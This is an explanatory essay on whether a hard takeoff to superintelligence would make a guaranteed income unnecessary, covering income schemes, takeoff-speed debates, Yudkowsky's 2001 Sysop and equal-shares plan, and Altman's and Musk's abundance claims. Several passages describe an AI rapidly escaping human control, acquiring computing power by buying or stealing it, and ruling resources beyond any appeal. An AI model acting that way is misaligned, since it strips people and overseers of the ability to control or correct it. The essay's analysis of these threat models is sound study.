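# Would a hard takeoff to superintelligence make a guaranteed income unnecessary?

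## What do "hard takeoff" and "guaranteed income" mean?

A guaranteed income is a public promise that nobody's income will fall below a set floor. A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to days, or at most weeks. Some writers on AI argue that a hard takeoff would make a guaranteed income unnecessary, because machines that capable would make everyone rich, or at least make everything cheap. This argument goes back to a 2001 exchange on an internet mailing list. Critics reply that the wealth might stay with whoever owns the machines, that people have to eat in the meantime, and that such a powerful AI might pursue goals that leave people out.

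### Forms of guaranteed income

The best-known form is universal basic income, an equal regular sum for everyone, whatever they earn. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2018) defines it as cash that is enough to live on without other earnings, shrinks slowly or not at all as earnings rise, and goes to a large part of the population, not just a chosen group such as single mothers. Some advocates also count payments too small to live on. No country was running a national scheme of this kind when the World Bank's *Exploring Universal Basic Income* (2020) came out, so claims about how one would work rest mostly on pilots and theory.

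A negative income tax provides the same guarantee through the tax system. A person with no earnings gets the full amount, G. Each dollar earned reduces the payment by a fixed fraction, t, so a person who earns Y gets G − tY. The payment reaches zero when earnings equal G/t. People who earn more pay tax, which funds the payments to everyone below that level.

The narrowest form of guaranteed income tops up only the incomes of people below a set floor, and withdraws the top-up quickly as they earn more. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American cash programme for poor single parents until 1996, cut benefits by a full dollar for each extra dollar of earnings for most of its history, according to Hoynes and Rothstein.

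Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 a year, the tax rate is 20 percent, and the average wage is $60,000. The first two figures come from a similar comparison in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, by the economist Mankiw (2019).

| Scheme | Person earning nothing | Person earning $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Receives $12,000, pays no tax, has $12,000 | Receives $12,000, pays $12,000 in tax, has $60,000 |
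| Negative income tax | Receives $12,000, has $12,000 | Receives nothing, pays nothing, has $60,000 |
| Floor for the poor only | Receives $12,000, has $12,000 | Receives nothing, has $60,000 less a share of the scheme's cost |

The universal basic income and the negative income tax leave people with the same net income at every level of earnings. Mankiw put a version of this choice to a group of Harvard undergraduates, and over 90 percent preferred the plan that paid only people on lower incomes, because they thought it absurd to send money to billionaires. The two plans were the same policy described differently, since the billionaire who gets a $12,000 cheque also pays $12,000 more in tax than under the other plan. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* (2023) proves that, in economies with a flat-rate income tax, a negative income tax can reproduce the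 results of a universal basic income exactly, and always with a smaller government budget, because the state collects less money only to pay it back to the same people.

The floor for the poor affects people on low wages differently from the other two schemes, under which someone who earns $10,000 ends up with $20,000. If the benefit under the floor falls by a dollar for each dollar earned, the same person ends up with $12,000, the same amount they would have had without working.

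Most of the ordinary debate over guaranteed income is about that effect and cost. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that $12,000 for every American adult would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about three quarters of all federal spending in 2017. They also expect a universal basic income to reduce how much people work, but add that this may not be a drawback if machines have taken the jobs anyway.

If wages disappear, the choice among the three schemes matters much less, because every adult without enough income from property moves into the "earning nothing" column and is entitled to the same $12,000 under each scheme. A tax on earnings would also raise nothing. Whether anyone would still need the money, and who could pay it, depends on what the AI that replaced the workers can do and on who controls it.

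### Superintelligence and the feedback loop

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introductory *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* notes that "much" and "practically" are vague. The definition covers social skill and judgement as well as science, so a superintelligence could negotiate and persuade better than any person, which matters for who ends up owning things.

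The case for expecting such a system to arrive quickly rests on a feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better than them at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

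That was too quick. The loop exists if AI can improve AI at all, but each round might yield less than the one before. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives his way of writing this down:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A smarter AI adds to the effort. If recalcitrance grows faster than optimization power, progress slows even though the AI is working on itself.

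Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher and leading proponent of hard takeoff, treated the same problem as one of investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much new thinking ability an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on self-improvement. He illustrated the possible answers with a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

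If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Each additional unit of effort produces less, so a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one, and hiring people stays cheaper. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". AI does a growing share of the world's intellectual work and economic growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until output takes between a month and a year to double. An "explosion" requires k well above 1 and fast returns, which an AI gets by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing existing computing power instead of waiting for new chip factories.

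The speed of a chain reaction depends partly on how quickly each round leads to the next. The first man-made chain reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes, because a small fraction of its neutrons emerged after a delay. Had k been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the uranium pile as a simple starting case, not as evidence about AI, but improvements to AI also differ in how soon they take effect. A change to software can take effect at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. Someone who believes that software alone can carry an AI to superintelligence will therefore expect a hard takeoff, while someone who thinks that each round of improvement needs new hardware will expect a slower one.

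Wider loops also run through the whole economy. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, describes two. In the first, better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic impact and attracts investment that pays for better AI. In the second, better AI speeds up progress in hardware, which makes computing cheaper and leads to better AI. Both loops depend on firms, budgets and factories, and the public would see their effects along the way.

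### How fast is fast?

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which all this happens, but people who argue about its speed have often measured different things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured the time from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it reaches what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He drew the lines there for a political reason. Governments and other institutions have time to react, and to test each new system before the next arrives, if takeoff lasts decades but not if it lasts days.

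"Hard takeoff" is the older term, and Yudkowsky used it to mean more than speed. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing usages, explains that he had in mind a single AI that quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent, also expected very rapid change, with world output doubling within months, but thought that many AI systems and many owners would share in it and that no one project would leave the rest behind. For anyone worried about income, this difference is at least as important as speed, because people in Hanson's world still trade, own things and pay taxes, while in Yudkowsky's one system may decide who gets what.

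Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed judging the speed of a takeoff by economic growth rather than by the AI itself. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would require rapid growth. Output would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, while an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

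History mostly fits the slow pattern. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the research group AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to prehistory for cases in which the economy doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, though estimates for those millennia are very rough. The record gives some reason to expect warning signs in the economy before the most dramatic growth. But the exceptions fall in a period that includes one of the largest changes ever in how people live, and AI would be a change of that kind.

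A takeoff can also be slow by the clock but fast by the economic test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but stays a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. Economic output would then jump suddenly, despite the gradual technical progress. The word "slow" also misleads newcomers, who tend to take it to mean "far off". In Christiano's view, AI transforms the economy earlier than the fast view implies, because weaker systems are already useful enough to do it.

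Here, a slow takeoff means that AI takes years or decades to go from human level to superintelligence, with large economic effects along the way, including the loss of wages. The transition period is the time between most people losing their wages and plentiful goods reaching them. It can last longer than the takeoff. An AI might become superintelligent in a week and still need months or years to build farms, power stations and houses.

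The question matters in late 2026 because many of the people who disagree about it no longer expect to wait decades for the answer. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that ten years earlier, people argued over whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who are relaxed about the dangers often expect it within five or ten years, and Cotra thinks people now disagree about what comes next. The fast view is that AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. The slow view is that the world still becomes unrecognisable, but over years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, just a modest boost to research or growth. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both said that governments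 will probably have to pay people whom machines put out of work. If the fast view is right, the whole transformation could take less time than a legislature needs to design such a scheme.

### Three senses of "unnecessary"

People who call a guaranteed income unnecessary after a hard takeoff can mean quite different things by it.

They may be making a claim about production and prices, that goods will cost nothing or so little that nobody has to think about the price. MIRI's introduction suggests that a superintelligence with the right motivations might eliminate shortages of food and energy. If that extended to everything people need, they would not need money to get it, and a monthly payment would be pointless.

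Or they may mean that somebody or something else will provide for people. Goods might still be scarce enough to need sharing out, but a controlling AI, meaning a single system powerful enough to decide how the world's resources are used, would see that everyone got a share. A company or a very rich owner could in principle do the same. (If the provider were a government bound by its own promise, that would be a guaranteed income under another name.) People would be well off as long as the provider kept providing, but they might have no way to make it continue. This claim is about the provider's motives and power, so showing that goods would be cheap does not establish it.

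The bleakest meaning is that nobody could honour a guarantee. In a written debate over Christiano's test, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether any warning would show up in the economy, and Yudkowsky's main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". No income scheme would affect that outcome. In a less extreme version, people survive but the state that made the promise has collapsed or can no longer tax whoever holds the wealth. "Unnecessary" is then the wrong word, because people would badly need the income and have nobody to collect it from.

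These meanings are easy to confuse because a guaranteed income would serve no purpose if an AI provided for everyone or if it killed everyone. Yudkowsky insists that a hard takeoff is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on the AI's goals. But someone who shows that a guarantee would make no difference in either of those cases still has to address a takeoff after which people are alive, governments function, goods have prices, and a few owners hold nearly all the wealth.

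## Why would a hard takeoff make a guaranteed income unnecessary?

In July 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list spent about a week arguing over whether governments should guarantee everyone an income. The list was an internet forum for people who hoped technology would soon let them live far longer and think far better. Many of them rejected the idea on principle, because the money would come from taxes. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (which later renamed itself MIRI), objected for a different reason. He thought AI might well be providing for everybody within the decade, making a government scheme unnecessary.

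The list's members were waiting for an event they called the Singularity. Yudkowsky used the word to mean the point when technology creates an intelligence greater than any human's, and he expected a hard takeoff to follow.

### A stop-gap before the Singularity

The quarrel began when Lee Corbin, a member of the list, complained that every safety net weakens people's habit of looking after themselves in the long run. In *'capitalist' character values* (2001), which gave the thread its name, the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick replied that the long run was nearly over. He argued that thrift and hard work were virtues for a world that carries on as before, which hardly anyone on the list expected. He wanted a tax-funded guaranteed income as a stop-gap for people born into poverty and people who had lost their jobs to new technology, who might need it for 20, 30 or even 50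 years.

Broderick speculatively suggested a modest guaranteed income of $25,000 a year for a family of four. People could take jobs on top of it and would pay it back through tax only once they earned more than some threshold, so the scheme resembled a negative income tax. This was his answer to a member who asked why anyone would work for the minimum wage if doing nothing paid the same. He also thought the question would stop mattering, because machines would eventually take over mowing lawns and hauling rubbish, as they had picking cotton.

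Broderick (1998) had already made a fuller case on the list, quoting his book *The Spike* (his name for the Singularity). Another member had asked how most people would survive the years of heavy automation before nanotechnology, or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Broderick answered that a guaranteed income would let people who had lost their jobs retrain or start a small business. He also argued that they were entitled to it, because generations of people had built the economy and technology that allowed a company to replace its whole workforce with robots. He therefore saw a guaranteed income as an inheritance owed to all the children of that society. This argument would still apply after a hard takeoff, since a superintelligence would also depend on what people had built before it.

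Broderick and Yudkowsky partly agreed about the world after the Singularity. In January 2001 Broderick wrote that general-purpose molecular factories might change the economy so radically that there was little point in planning for what came after them. He meant his scheme for the years before those factories arrived.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky first sent his answer to Broderick privately, then posted it on 23 July at Broderick's request. In this message, *Re: 'capitalist' character values* (2001), he divided the problem according to what was putting people out of work.

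He declined to form an opinion if the cause was something other than very efficient AI. Much of the debate seemed to him to be about whose fault poverty was, which he did not care about. He was working on a technology that would turn the moral question "into nonsense".

In his second case, efficient AI puts people out of work without a hard takeoff. A Friendly AI, his term for one designed to be benevolent towards people, would want money only as a means to an end, so it might provide for those who needed help. He said this might be one of the few plausible ways to get a guaranteed income without a government. He thought the whole case highly implausible, and said he mentioned it only so that nobody could accuse him of ignoring it.

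The problem with the second case is that an AI run by a company has no earnings to give away, because the company collects the revenue. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky imagined one employed by the advertising firm DoubleClick that refuses to target cigarette adverts. A human employee could refuse on the same grounds, but neither the employee nor the AI would be entitled to give the firm's profits to the unemployed.

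In the third case, a hard takeoff, he expected no problems, "quite the opposite". An AI with nanotechnology could give poor and rich people what they wanted with equal ease, and their wealth would probably not affect its decisions. Everyone would get an equal piece of the Solar System.

From this Yudkowsky concluded that if the Singularity came in 2010, a guaranteed income would be neither necessary nor desirable at any point in the next decade. He thought it undesirable because he worried that it would cut production before society could absorb the loss. He thought it unnecessary because of the third case, but this does not quite follow, since an AI that provides for everyone in 2010 would not help someone who loses a job in 2003. The conclusion also requires that few people lose their living before the takeoff, or that those who do can manage for several years without help. A hard takeoff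 gives some reason to expect few such losses, because the AI would not spend years near human level, competing for jobs. But Broderick's unemployed had lost their work to ordinary automation or had never had much work, so they belonged to the first case, on which Yudkowsky had no opinion.

### From takeoff to a share of the Solar System

Yudkowsky had described how the AI would do all this five weeks earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*. The central figure is what he called a Transition Guide, a Friendly AI that has become superintelligent and has made whatever tools it needs to bring humanity safely through the change. After a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wrote, it would "presumably" take four steps:

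1. It develops nanotechnology by the fastest available route.
2. It builds a Sysop, or turns itself into one. The name is short for "system operator", and a Sysop would run the matter of the Solar System as an operating system runs a computer.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic robots, or with something smaller still if physics allows it.
4. It offers every living person a choice. They can upload, which means moving their mind into a computer, and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System (there were about six billion people in 2001). Or they can stay on Earth, for good or while they think it over.

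For the first step, he suggested using proteins, which already serve as tiny machines in living cells. A stretch of DNA specifies a chain of amino acids, the chain folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An AI that had mastered protein folding could design proteins to serve as machine parts, order the DNA from one laboratory and have another make the proteins from it. Laboratories sold both services in 2001, so the AI would only have to wait for them to fill the order.

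Part of this has since been tested. By 2022 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, but no molecular factories followed. This suggests that the step from knowing how proteins fold to making whatever one likes is longer than Yudkowsky implied. It doesn't settle the matter, because predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing new ones that assemble themselves into a working factory, and a superintelligence might manage that too. Yudkowsky also thought that nanotechnology was probably not strictly needed, since an intelligence so far beyond ours would be enormously powerful even without it. That may be true, but it gives no way to estimate how long the food and houses would take.

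The second step matters most for who gets what. Yudkowsky called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do nearly anything people asked, but would refuse to kill anyone, upload anyone against their will, or let anyone use more than their share of the Solar System.

Yudkowsky used Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most of humanity lives as software in many independent communities, to explain why there should be only one superintelligent AI. Suppose that each new superintelligent AI founded a community and set its rules. Most might be good, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would take over everybody who did not already have perfect defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that a hundred of them would include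 no aggressor would be 37 percent, and for five hundred it would be less than 1 percent. Perfect defences would also let the ruler of a community create trillions of minds and torture them, because nobody outside could get in to stop it.

With a single Sysop, people run the risk of a bad AI only once. The argument therefore works if the first AI is about as likely to be good as later ones would be, and if it can keep the later ones in check. But everything anyone owns would also depend on that first AI. A title deed or share certificate would have value only if the Sysop recognised it. In Yudkowsky's picture it recognises neither, and the company that built the AI gets the same share as everyone else.

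Leaving out the Sun, that share, a six-billionth of the Solar System's mass, would be roughly 440 trillion tonnes, most of it hydrogen and helium from Jupiter and Saturn. A person with a body would have little use for this, but an uploaded mind could use it for computing power and energy. Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave the Earth to those who stayed behind, provided that they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. Again without the Sun, that is about 13 million people. He did not explain how they would divide the planet or what they would live on, though people who kept ordinary bodies and lives would still need food.

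All of this was a guess about what a benevolent AI would decide. The AI, rather than its programmers, would choose whether to create the Sysop and the equal shares, depending on whether it judged that they led to the best result. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his speculations might be as wrong as the best guesses of a thousand years ago. He was less careful in the July message, where he gave the equal piece of the Solar System as a reason not to worry about income.

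### Copying oneself into poverty

Equal shares are hard to maintain among people who can copy themselves. Suppose that ten uploaded people each hold a tenth of everything, and one of them makes ninety copies. If the Sysop then divides everything equally among the hundred people, the copier and the copies together hold 91 percent, and each of the other nine drops from 10 percent to 1. Everyone has a reason to copy first, and copying is quick. A person who doubles 33 times becomes more than eight billion people. Yudkowsky worried in a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI* that humanity might clone itself "into abject poverty three subjective seconds after the Singularity".

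He proposed two rules to prevent it. Under the first, the Sysop would divide the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time, and keep track of property from then on. Under the second, anyone who created a new person would have to give them, from their own share, what he called a Minimum Living Space, which is enough matter, energy and computing power for a full life. He suggested enough to think at full speed and keep forming new memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from the nearest star. If the Minimum Living Space is m, a person with a share of size S could create at most S/m − 1 others while keeping the minimum for themselves.

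Members of the list had already discussed this problem as it applies to ordinary humans. In February 2001 Greg Burch objected that under a guaranteed income parents would decide how many children to have and everybody else would pay for them. Broderick replied that the payment would be too small to tempt anyone to have more children, and that families tend to shrink once people can count on their children surviving. Barbara Lamar (2001), who favoured a guarantee, thought that unless nanotechnology provided a "free lunch", the guarantee would need limits on births and on immigration into the group it covered, and would work best in small communities whose members had agreed to those limits.

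Yudkowsky's rule is a limit of the same kind, and he needed it even with the free lunch. He suggested that new computing power might become available faster than people could copy themselves, which would make the rule unnecessary, but that could not last. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space we can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling at a steady rate will eventually outgrow it. Someone would therefore still have to keep track of who owns what, however rich the Solar System is.

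The rule protects people when they are created, but Yudkowsky set out no protection for someone who later gambles away their share or makes a bad trade. It also gives equal shares only to the first generation. Those six billion people each start with an enormous share, while anyone created later has a right only to the minimum.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case looks like this:

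1. **Speed.** The takeoff is hard, so there is no long period in which machines have taken people's wages and nothing has replaced them.
2. **Production.** The superintelligence can turn what it knows into food, shelter and other goods almost as quickly.
3. **Control.** There is one controlling AI, and no owner, company or government can stop it from sharing out the world's resources.
4. **Equal concern.** That AI gives everyone's interests the same weight and ignores how much they owned before.
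5. **Sufficiency.** An equal share is enough for a good life, and remains enough.

If all five hold, nobody needs a government to guarantee an income.

A hard takeoff supplies only the first premise. It makes the third more likely, since an AI that pulls ahead in a few days leaves rivals no time to catch up, but it doesn't determine the AI's goals. Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss the fear that the Singularity would be kind only to the rich. He argued that this would require both a slow Singularity and the absence of a Friendly AI, but an AI could go through a hard takeoff and then faithfully serve the company that built it. The first three premises would hold, the fourth would fail, and everyone outside the company would depend on its generosity. Yudkowsky no longer expects the fourth premise to come true by default. According to AI Frontiers' summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone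 Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

Corbin's version of the argument did not require a controlling AI. He estimated that Bill Gates owned about ten million times what a poor person needs to stay alive. He argued that once the richest people owned a trillion or ten trillion times that amount, a few compassionate ones would pay for everybody, and the state would not have to take anything by force. His arithmetic is correct, since someone with a trillion times that amount could support six billion people with 0.6 percent of their fortune. But being able to spare money is a poor guide to whether someone will give it away, as Yudkowsky later argued about superintelligence in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

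Samantha Atkins (2001), another member of the list, replied to Corbin that the world could already feed everyone and that the main barriers were political. If she was right, the fifth premise was already true of food in 2001, yet people still went hungry. This suggests that the argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises.

Peter McCluskey (2001) doubted that the Singularity would make a guarantee easier to afford, because the list of necessities would grow along with wealth. He argued that nobody would settle for food and a room if others were buying uploads, better minds or a home on an asteroid safe from runaway nanotechnology. He also pointed out that nobody has found a level of wealth above which more money is no longer associated with a longer life. He was objecting to a guarantee funded by taxpayers. Equal shares would weaken the objection at first, since nobody could buy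 what others could not, but it would apply again once people had traded for a while and some had spent their shares on copies of themselves.

### A change of guarantor

Yudkowsky's plan for the world after a hard takeoff includes something very like the policy he was arguing against. Every living person is entitled to an equal amount, as under a universal basic income. The main difference in form is that the Sysop hands over a stock of wealth once, while Broderick's government would pay an income every year. A large enough stock can support a person just as well, unless they lose it, whereas someone who wastes a yearly payment gets another the next year.

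So the argument shows, at most, that a hard takeoff would make the *state* unnecessary as guarantor. People would still need somebody to set and record their shares and stop others from taking them, and the Sysop would do this. Yudkowsky wrote in July that a benevolent AI could open a path to a guaranteed income "without the need for government". He was describing the second case, but the phrase fits the third at least as well.

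A well-meaning Sysop would avoid three problems with a government's guaranteed income: a legislature can repeal it, a recession can shrink the taxes that pay for it, and rich people can move their money abroad. But people who dislike what their government pays them can vote it out or take it to court, and they could do neither to a Sysop. Atkins objected to this when she asked whether a superintelligence "divvying up the solar system and telling us what will be" could really work, though her main question was how people would come to understand work.

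### The years before 2010, and after

The Singularity did not come in 2010, but Yudkowsky had raised that date only as a hypothetical. Two days before his message about the three cases, he had corrected Broderick for calling him an optimist who thought real AI would arrive within ten years. He said he thought it *could* arrive in that time with enough support, and that humanity might well need it by then and not get it. On 23 July, however, he wrote that he did not expect the Singularity to be delayed until 2030, which is still a few years away.

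A missed date doesn't refute the conditional claim either. "If there is a hard takeoff, nobody will need a guaranteed income" can be true even if the takeoff comes late or never. But the claim was of little use to anyone deciding in 2001 whether to support a guarantee, because they didn't know the date. A person who gave a hard takeoff a 10 percent chance each year would have expected to wait ten years on average, with a 35 percent chance of waiting longer. Broderick's range of 20 to 50 years, which runs from 2021 to 2051, has held up better.

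Corbin asked Atkins whether she was so sure the Singularity was near that all such questions were academic, and she was not. Her main objection to Yudkowsky was that the world had to reach the Singularity intact. "How will we get to Singularity", she asked, if the world before it "rips itself apart?" She agreed with him that it did not matter whose fault poverty was. But she thought people could not leave hard moral questions to the Singularity, just as they could not leave them to heaven, and she accused him of preaching "the sweet by and by".

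Atkins was thinking of automation. She wrote that over time, more and more people would be unable to do any job well enough for an employer to pay them a living wage. When Corbin proposed waiting for the compassionate rich, she asked, "In the meantime what? Starvation?" Corbin replied, with some justification, that very few Americans starve. Atkins answered that this was beside the point and that he still hadn't explained what he would do as a high-tech economy needed fewer people.

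*Creating Friendly AI* contains a further reason to accept her objection. Yudkowsky warned that if the public turned against AI research, or governments banned it, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state, which would care less about making its AI benevolent. Large numbers of people who have lost their jobs to machines and have nothing to live on are a likely source of such a backlash. If a guaranteed income kept them from turning against AI, it would make the fourth premise more likely to hold, and so could help bring about the outcome that was supposed to make it unnecessary. The effect might be small, and it disappears if the takeoff comes before many people have lost their jobs to AI.

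## Could goods become so cheap that nobody needs an income?

Yudkowsky's argument depended on a benevolent AI that would give everyone a share of the Solar System. Another argument for the same conclusion relies on market competition instead. Most things cost money chiefly because people must be paid to make them. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, competing sellers would have to cut their prices almost to zero. Someone with no income could then live well, so a guaranteed income would be unnecessary.

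### What the price of a loaf pays for

The price of a loaf of bread covers the baker's wages, the flour, the oven, the rent of the shop and the owner's profit. Most of these costs break down further. The price of the flour covers farm work, the use of a tractor and the rent of a field, and the price of the tractor covers factory work, steel and the use of a factory. Ultimately, these costs consist of wages for work, returns to the owners of equipment, and rent for land and natural resources such as ore and oil.

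Wages and other earnings from work are the largest part of the price of goods and services. Their share of national income, called the labour share, is somewhat more than half in the United States. So if AI made labour free and changed nothing else, prices would fall by a little more than half on average, leaving goods far from free.

For goods to get close to free, machines would have to become so plentiful that their owners could charge only a little for them. That could happen if robots built more robots, but the owners would also have to compete. A company with the only capable robots could set its prices just below what human workers would cost and keep the difference. Even with perfect competition, prices would still include rent for land and natural resources.

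Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the best-known version of the argument in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He imagines robots using solar power to build a house "on land you already own" from materials they mine on the spot. The house would cost about as much as hiring the robots, which would be cheap if other robots had made them. The title refers to the rule that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman imagines the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 99 percent in a little over 13 years.

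The example leaves out the cost of land, which in many cities is more than the cost of the house. Altman does acknowledge that while televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper in the US over the previous couple of decades, housing, health care and higher education had become much more expensive. Health care and education depend heavily on the time of skilled people, so AI doctors and teachers might bring those prices down quickly. Altman's later essay *Three Observations* (2025) says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The price of a medical opinion from an AI could fall at something like that speed, but the price of a hospital bed could not, at least until robots are building the hospitals.

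### Altman, Musk and Taelin

Altman expected prices to collapse and still thought people would need money. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, he warns that most people will end up worse off than they are now if public policy does not adapt. He proposes an American Equity Fund, which would take 2.5 percent of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of all privately held land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get an annual payment in cash and shares. Altman has since cooled on universal basic income and become "much more interested" in collective ownership, according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). People would still receive something of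 value under all of these plans.

Elon Musk's view is less clear. In an April 2026 post, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*, Musk proposed a "universal high income", paid in federal government cheques, as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He said the cheques would cause no inflation because the output of goods and services would grow far faster than the money supply. In July he told *The Economist* that AI and robots would make money irrelevant by 2036, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. At the White House on 29 September, he again spoke of "universal HIGH income", along with better medical care for everyone in the world than he gets now, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. By December he was predicting a "universal epic income"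 within five to ten years, enough for anyone to visit the Moon or Mars. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, notes that Musk did not explain how the robots would make people in general richer.

If money will not matter, there is no reason to send anyone a cheque. Musk's two predictions are therefore consistent only if the cheques are temporary and stop once goods become nearly free. That would make his position close to the one Broderick took in 2001.

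The programmer Victor Taelin put the conclusion most bluntly in July 2026, and said that no basic income will be needed.

Widerquist (2026), a long-standing advocate of basic income, replies to Musk in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. A universal high income is an unconditional payment to everyone, so it is just a larger universal basic income. Widerquist considers Musk's claim about inflation possible but wishful, and expects that the government would eventually have to tax the well-off to restrain their spending. Musk's reasoning does hold for the average price. If spending doubles while the quantity of goods triples, prices fall by a third on average. But rents can rise even when average prices fall, and people with little money spend much of it on rent.

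Musk has also suggested that ordinary people could get rich by renting robots. Tim Pool, who hosted the podcast where Musk made the December prediction, asked him where the average person would get the money to buy anything. Musk answered that people could lease robots and would need no capital as long as the robots earned more than the lease cost. He said a contractor with 20 robots would earn about 20 times as much. That might be true of the first contractor to try it, but once every contractor has 20 robots, customers can choose among 20 times as much labour, and the price of a job falls towards the cost of leasing the robots that do it. Musk's case for cheap goods relies on the same competition, so he should also expect it to reduce what contractors earn.

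### Earlier forecasts of plenty

Gioino recalls two older predictions of this kind. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought in 1930 that a 15-hour working week would be enough by about 2030. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would probably enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people would become but wrong about what they would do with the wealth, since most kept working and bought more. Nuclear fuel did turn out to be cheap, but Strauss's forecast failed because most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the power station, and households also have to pay for the wires. This matters for AI because when one input becomes almost free, the price of the product falls only by that input's share of the cost.

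Neither precedent is strong evidence against cheap goods from a superintelligence that could do every kind of work, since nuclear power only replaced one fuel with another. But they do give a reason to ask what other costs go into the price of goods. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, lists what Musk's forecast requires besides better AI, including cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy. Without a takeoff, the effect could be small. Kanchwala cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 1 percent to the size of the economy by 2035. That estimate is reasonable only if AI stays far short of superintelligence, so it is weak evidence about a hard takeoff.

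Price data will soon provide a test of this idea. In late 2025 Musk guessed that output would be growing faster than the money supply within three years, and that prices might then fall. According to Fortune (2025), analysts generally expected AI to slow inflation but not make prices fall.

### A $20,000 basket at $200

Suppose one person's food, housing, clothing, heating and medical care cost $20,000 a year, and a fifth of this is payment for land, mostly through rent. These figures are invented to show how much a fall in prices would reduce the total. The last column gives the yearly cost of buying this basket for everyone in the United States, about 340 million people.

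| Prices | One year's basket | How long $10,000 in savings lasts | Cost for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $20,000 | 6 months | $6.8 trillion |
| Everything 99 percent cheaper | $200 | 50 years | $68 billion |
| Everything except land 99 percent cheaper | $4,160 | 2.4 years | $1.4 trillion |

A person with no income or savings could not buy what they need even if the price fell from $20,000 to $200. In a market, they could live without help only if goods were free, and sellers rarely give away goods that cost them money to provide. They do so mainly when collecting payment would cost more than the goods are worth, as with tap water in a restaurant.

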